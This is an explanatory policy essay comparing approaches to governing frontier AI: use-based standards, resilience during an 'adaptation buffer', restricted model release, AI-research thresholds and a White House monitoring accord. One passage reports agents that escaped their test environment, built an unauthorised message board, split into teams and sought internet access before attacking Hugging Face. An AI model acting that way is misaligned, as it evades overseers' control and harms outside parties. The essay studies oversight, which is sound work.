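Most of the AI work that worries Washington and Beijing happens inside a few American companies, so domestic rules for those companies matter at least as much as international agreements. People who propose such rules disagree mainly about what to regulate. Some would regulate what people use AI for, some would focus on preparing society for misuse, and others would control who gets the strongest models or how companies use AI to build more AI.

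### Rules for uses

Horowitz and Kahn would regulate the uses of AI. They write that existing institutions cover almost every area where companies or governments might apply AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. They want to update these institutions instead of building an IAEA for AI. They would follow the example of bodies that set rules for things nearly everyone has, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

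The 193 member governments of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) agree on technical standards for things like pilots' licences and runway lights. Each government writes the standards into its own law or tells ICAO where it departs from them, and ICAO's auditors check how well governments supervise their airlines. ICAO can't fine anyone, but other governments can restrict airlines from a country with poor supervision, so a country that wants its planes to land abroad has a strong reason to comply. Since nearly every country wants AI, aviation's rules look like a better fit for it than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

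Like a drug regulator for AI, this approach would miss a company that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one. An article in Lawfare makes a similar complaint about licensing models before release, because some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use internally.

International standards are also slow. A new ICAO standard takes about two years to go from proposal to taking effect. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year, effective compute would grow 81-fold in that time. At twice that pace, it would grow more than 6,500-fold. Horowitz and Kahn could reply that a good standard tests results. An autopilot has to land the plane however its software was developed, and that test doesn't go out of date when the software improves. This reply works for products, but it doesn't cover models that never become products.

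### Getting ready before an ability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments can't keep a dangerous AI ability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing any given ability falls so fast. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would only have to watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

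Toner calls the time between the best models gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to build defences. Against hacking, they could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack and help power and water companies rework their security. Against engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. Keeping new models private for a while would lengthen the buffer, and so would better forecasts of which dangerous abilities are coming. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to reduce the harm from AI abilities that spread, as well as trying to influence which abilities spread.

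Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology that will change the economy gradually. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they argue that resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, is cheaper and sturdier than non-proliferation. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To enforce non-proliferation, a government would have to control open-weight models, which means deciding what people may publish, and then even paid access to capable models.

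Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs called fuzzers feed huge numbers of odd inputs into software to see what makes it crash, and they have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were rougher. In the early days of the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

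If AI rapidly speeds up AI research, the buffer between a dangerous ability first appearing and becoming common may be too short to use. Suppose a model with such an ability costs $100 million to train at first, and the ability becomes common once the cost falls to $1 million. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that takes about four years. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency rises ninefold a year and the same fall takes about two years. Theft, open-weight releases and distillation can cut either period to months. That can be enough time for a software company to fix a flaw, which may take only days, but not to develop a universal flu vaccine.

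Toner accepts this, writing "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because nobody has experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

Another problem for Kapoor and Narayanan is that their economic argument, if right, is a reason to expect defences to arrive late. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to change how they work. A hospital replacing its old software faces this delay, but they acknowledge that attackers can skip it. They list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk, and they describe the American government as bad at the patient, many-sided work that resilience requires.

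Supporters of investing in defences can still answer that faster progress would hurt non-proliferation too, since one breakthrough that let developers train models with far fewer chips would defeat limits on chips. A government that had invested in defences would at least still have them.

### A company decides who gets the model

In 2026 Anthropic created an adaptation buffer of its own, a form of non-proliferation run by a company without a treaty or inspectors. In April its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, such as technology companies and banks, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June it added 150 organisations, in 15 countries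 according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The closed period lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, and kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for approved users. Anthropic's lead over other developers probably lasted longer. Epoch AI estimated that month that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. On that estimate, other models would have caught up around November.

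By then Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. An older model answers instead of Fable when a filter detects a high-risk hacking request or most kinds of biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. It also gives some evidence that the buffer has been useful. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that each round of work with successive Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs. But he also says that Mythos 5.2 found flaws at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1, so the earlier rounds had missed many, and developers have to race to repair software again with each stronger model.

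Gibbons compares this kind of control with the custody of warheads. The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Soldiers guard them, and technical safeguards prevent unauthorised use. Gibbons considers the limited release of Mythos a modest step towards such control, but notes that AI companies depend on distributing their products quickly and widely. Fable's filter also has a harder task than a warhead's lock. The lock only has to block use until someone enters the right code, while the filter has to let millions of people through and predict which few are dangerous.

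A model can also leave custody by itself. Gibbons describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment before attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had a task that its designers thought impossible. They built an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided into teams and worked out that they needed internet access to succeed. Gibbons concludes that surety looks much easier for nuclear weapons than for AI. She proposes stricter test environments, delays before public release and tight limits on recursive self-improvement.

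The strongest objection to restricted release is that the company chooses who gets the advantage. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that gives the US government a small part in that choice. It invites developers to give federal agencies their most capable models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A classified benchmark will determine which models qualify, and officials will help choose the partners who get early access. In CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute says that so much discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it is fighting, like Anthropic. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate software repairs, including for rural hospitals and community banks, which is close to what advocates of resilience want.

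Anthropic also tried to restrict the design loop. The first version of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 described limits on the model's help with developing leading AI models, including building training systems and designing AI chips. Customers who ran into these limits would get worse help without being told. Two days later Anthropic corrected the document and called this the initial version of the safeguard. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepted the filters for hacking and biology, which tell users when they apply, but called this safeguard damaging.

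Anthropic said it set the limits because of the risk of speeding up AI development as a whole. But they applied to its customers and not to its own researchers, who had stronger models. A control like this slows rivals more than it slows the leader, and Anthropic benefits from that. It might still be worth having if the leader is the more careful developer, but outsiders would have to trust that it is.

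### Thresholds for AI research

The leading developers have also written rules for themselves that apply when their models become good enough at AI research.

| Company and version | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress | Security research, full logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review |
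| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use |
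| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same review, with security against more capable attackers |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the threshold in the most detail. The company has crossed it if it can "observe or expect double the rate of progress" and if AI plausibly accounts for much of the change. Progress means the gain in what models can do. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, or ninefold together, then doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in a year. Doubling researchers' output wouldn't necessarily be enough to cross the threshold.

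Anthropic also tries to exclude cases where the pace of progress doubles once and then levels off. A doubling counts only if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, which amounts to a forecast that r, the returns to research, is above 1.

The company also has to apply the definition to itself. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgement than it liked. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence in May and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

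That possibility came up in November. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.88 times as fast, with an uncertainty range of 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that the model had not doubled it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that the company couldn't rule out a doubling when 32 of its 100 recalculations came out at 2 or more. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold, according to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

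A day after releasing the model, Anthropic acknowledged in an update to its stock market filing that it had met the threshold, meaning that AI was speeding up its research enough to trigger its own safety rules. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

The trigger didn't stop any work. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't make a more capable model safe. It dropped that promise in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current policy lists the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. They include security against leading states'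 hackers and controls that even the company's chief executive couldn't bypass.

This is the main objection to rules that companies write for themselves, and Anthropic's business strengthens it. In September Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call, while Huang and Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. But Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Such a company can adopt better logs and security, but it can hardly stop on its own.

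People who doubt that AI research will accelerate much instead object that a rule triggered by the pace of research guards against the wrong risk. If r is well below 1, automation brings a burst of progress that then fades. Dangerous abilities would still spread through ordinary progress, including from developers that have no thresholds. Stopping research at the threshold would also delay useful work, such as better software for defenders, to prevent an explosion that would not have happened.

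The speed at which AI accelerates its own development matters more for some rules than for others. Logs, security and outside review cost a rich company little and are useful even if the feedback is slow. A pause is very expensive if the feedback is slow, but may be the only measure that works in time if it is fast. Resilience pays off when there are years to prepare. While the speed of the feedback remains uncertain, inexpensive development rules and investment in defences are both easier to justify than a policy that assumes it will be fast or slow.

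### Who checks the companies?

The law has begun to cover how companies use their own models internally, but only to a limited extent. California's SB 53, which drew on the companies' own frameworks and took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A doubling in the pace of research is not such an incident, so officials might not learn of it from these summaries.

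The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, during training as well as after release.
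2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's first layer covers training, so unlike rules for uses, it reaches models that a company never sells. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also didn't agree on a common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company could choose its own.

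AI companies' record on earlier promises is a bad sign for future ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made in 2023. The average score was 52 percent, but only 17 percent for securing model weights, the commitment closest to nuclear custody. The scores are based on public information, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would have scored badly.

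On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates for the new accord. By the end of the month, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold its first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and the company finished training three new models between July and October. An auditor who starts in January and works at METR's speed would report in the spring, quite possibly on models the company had already replaced.
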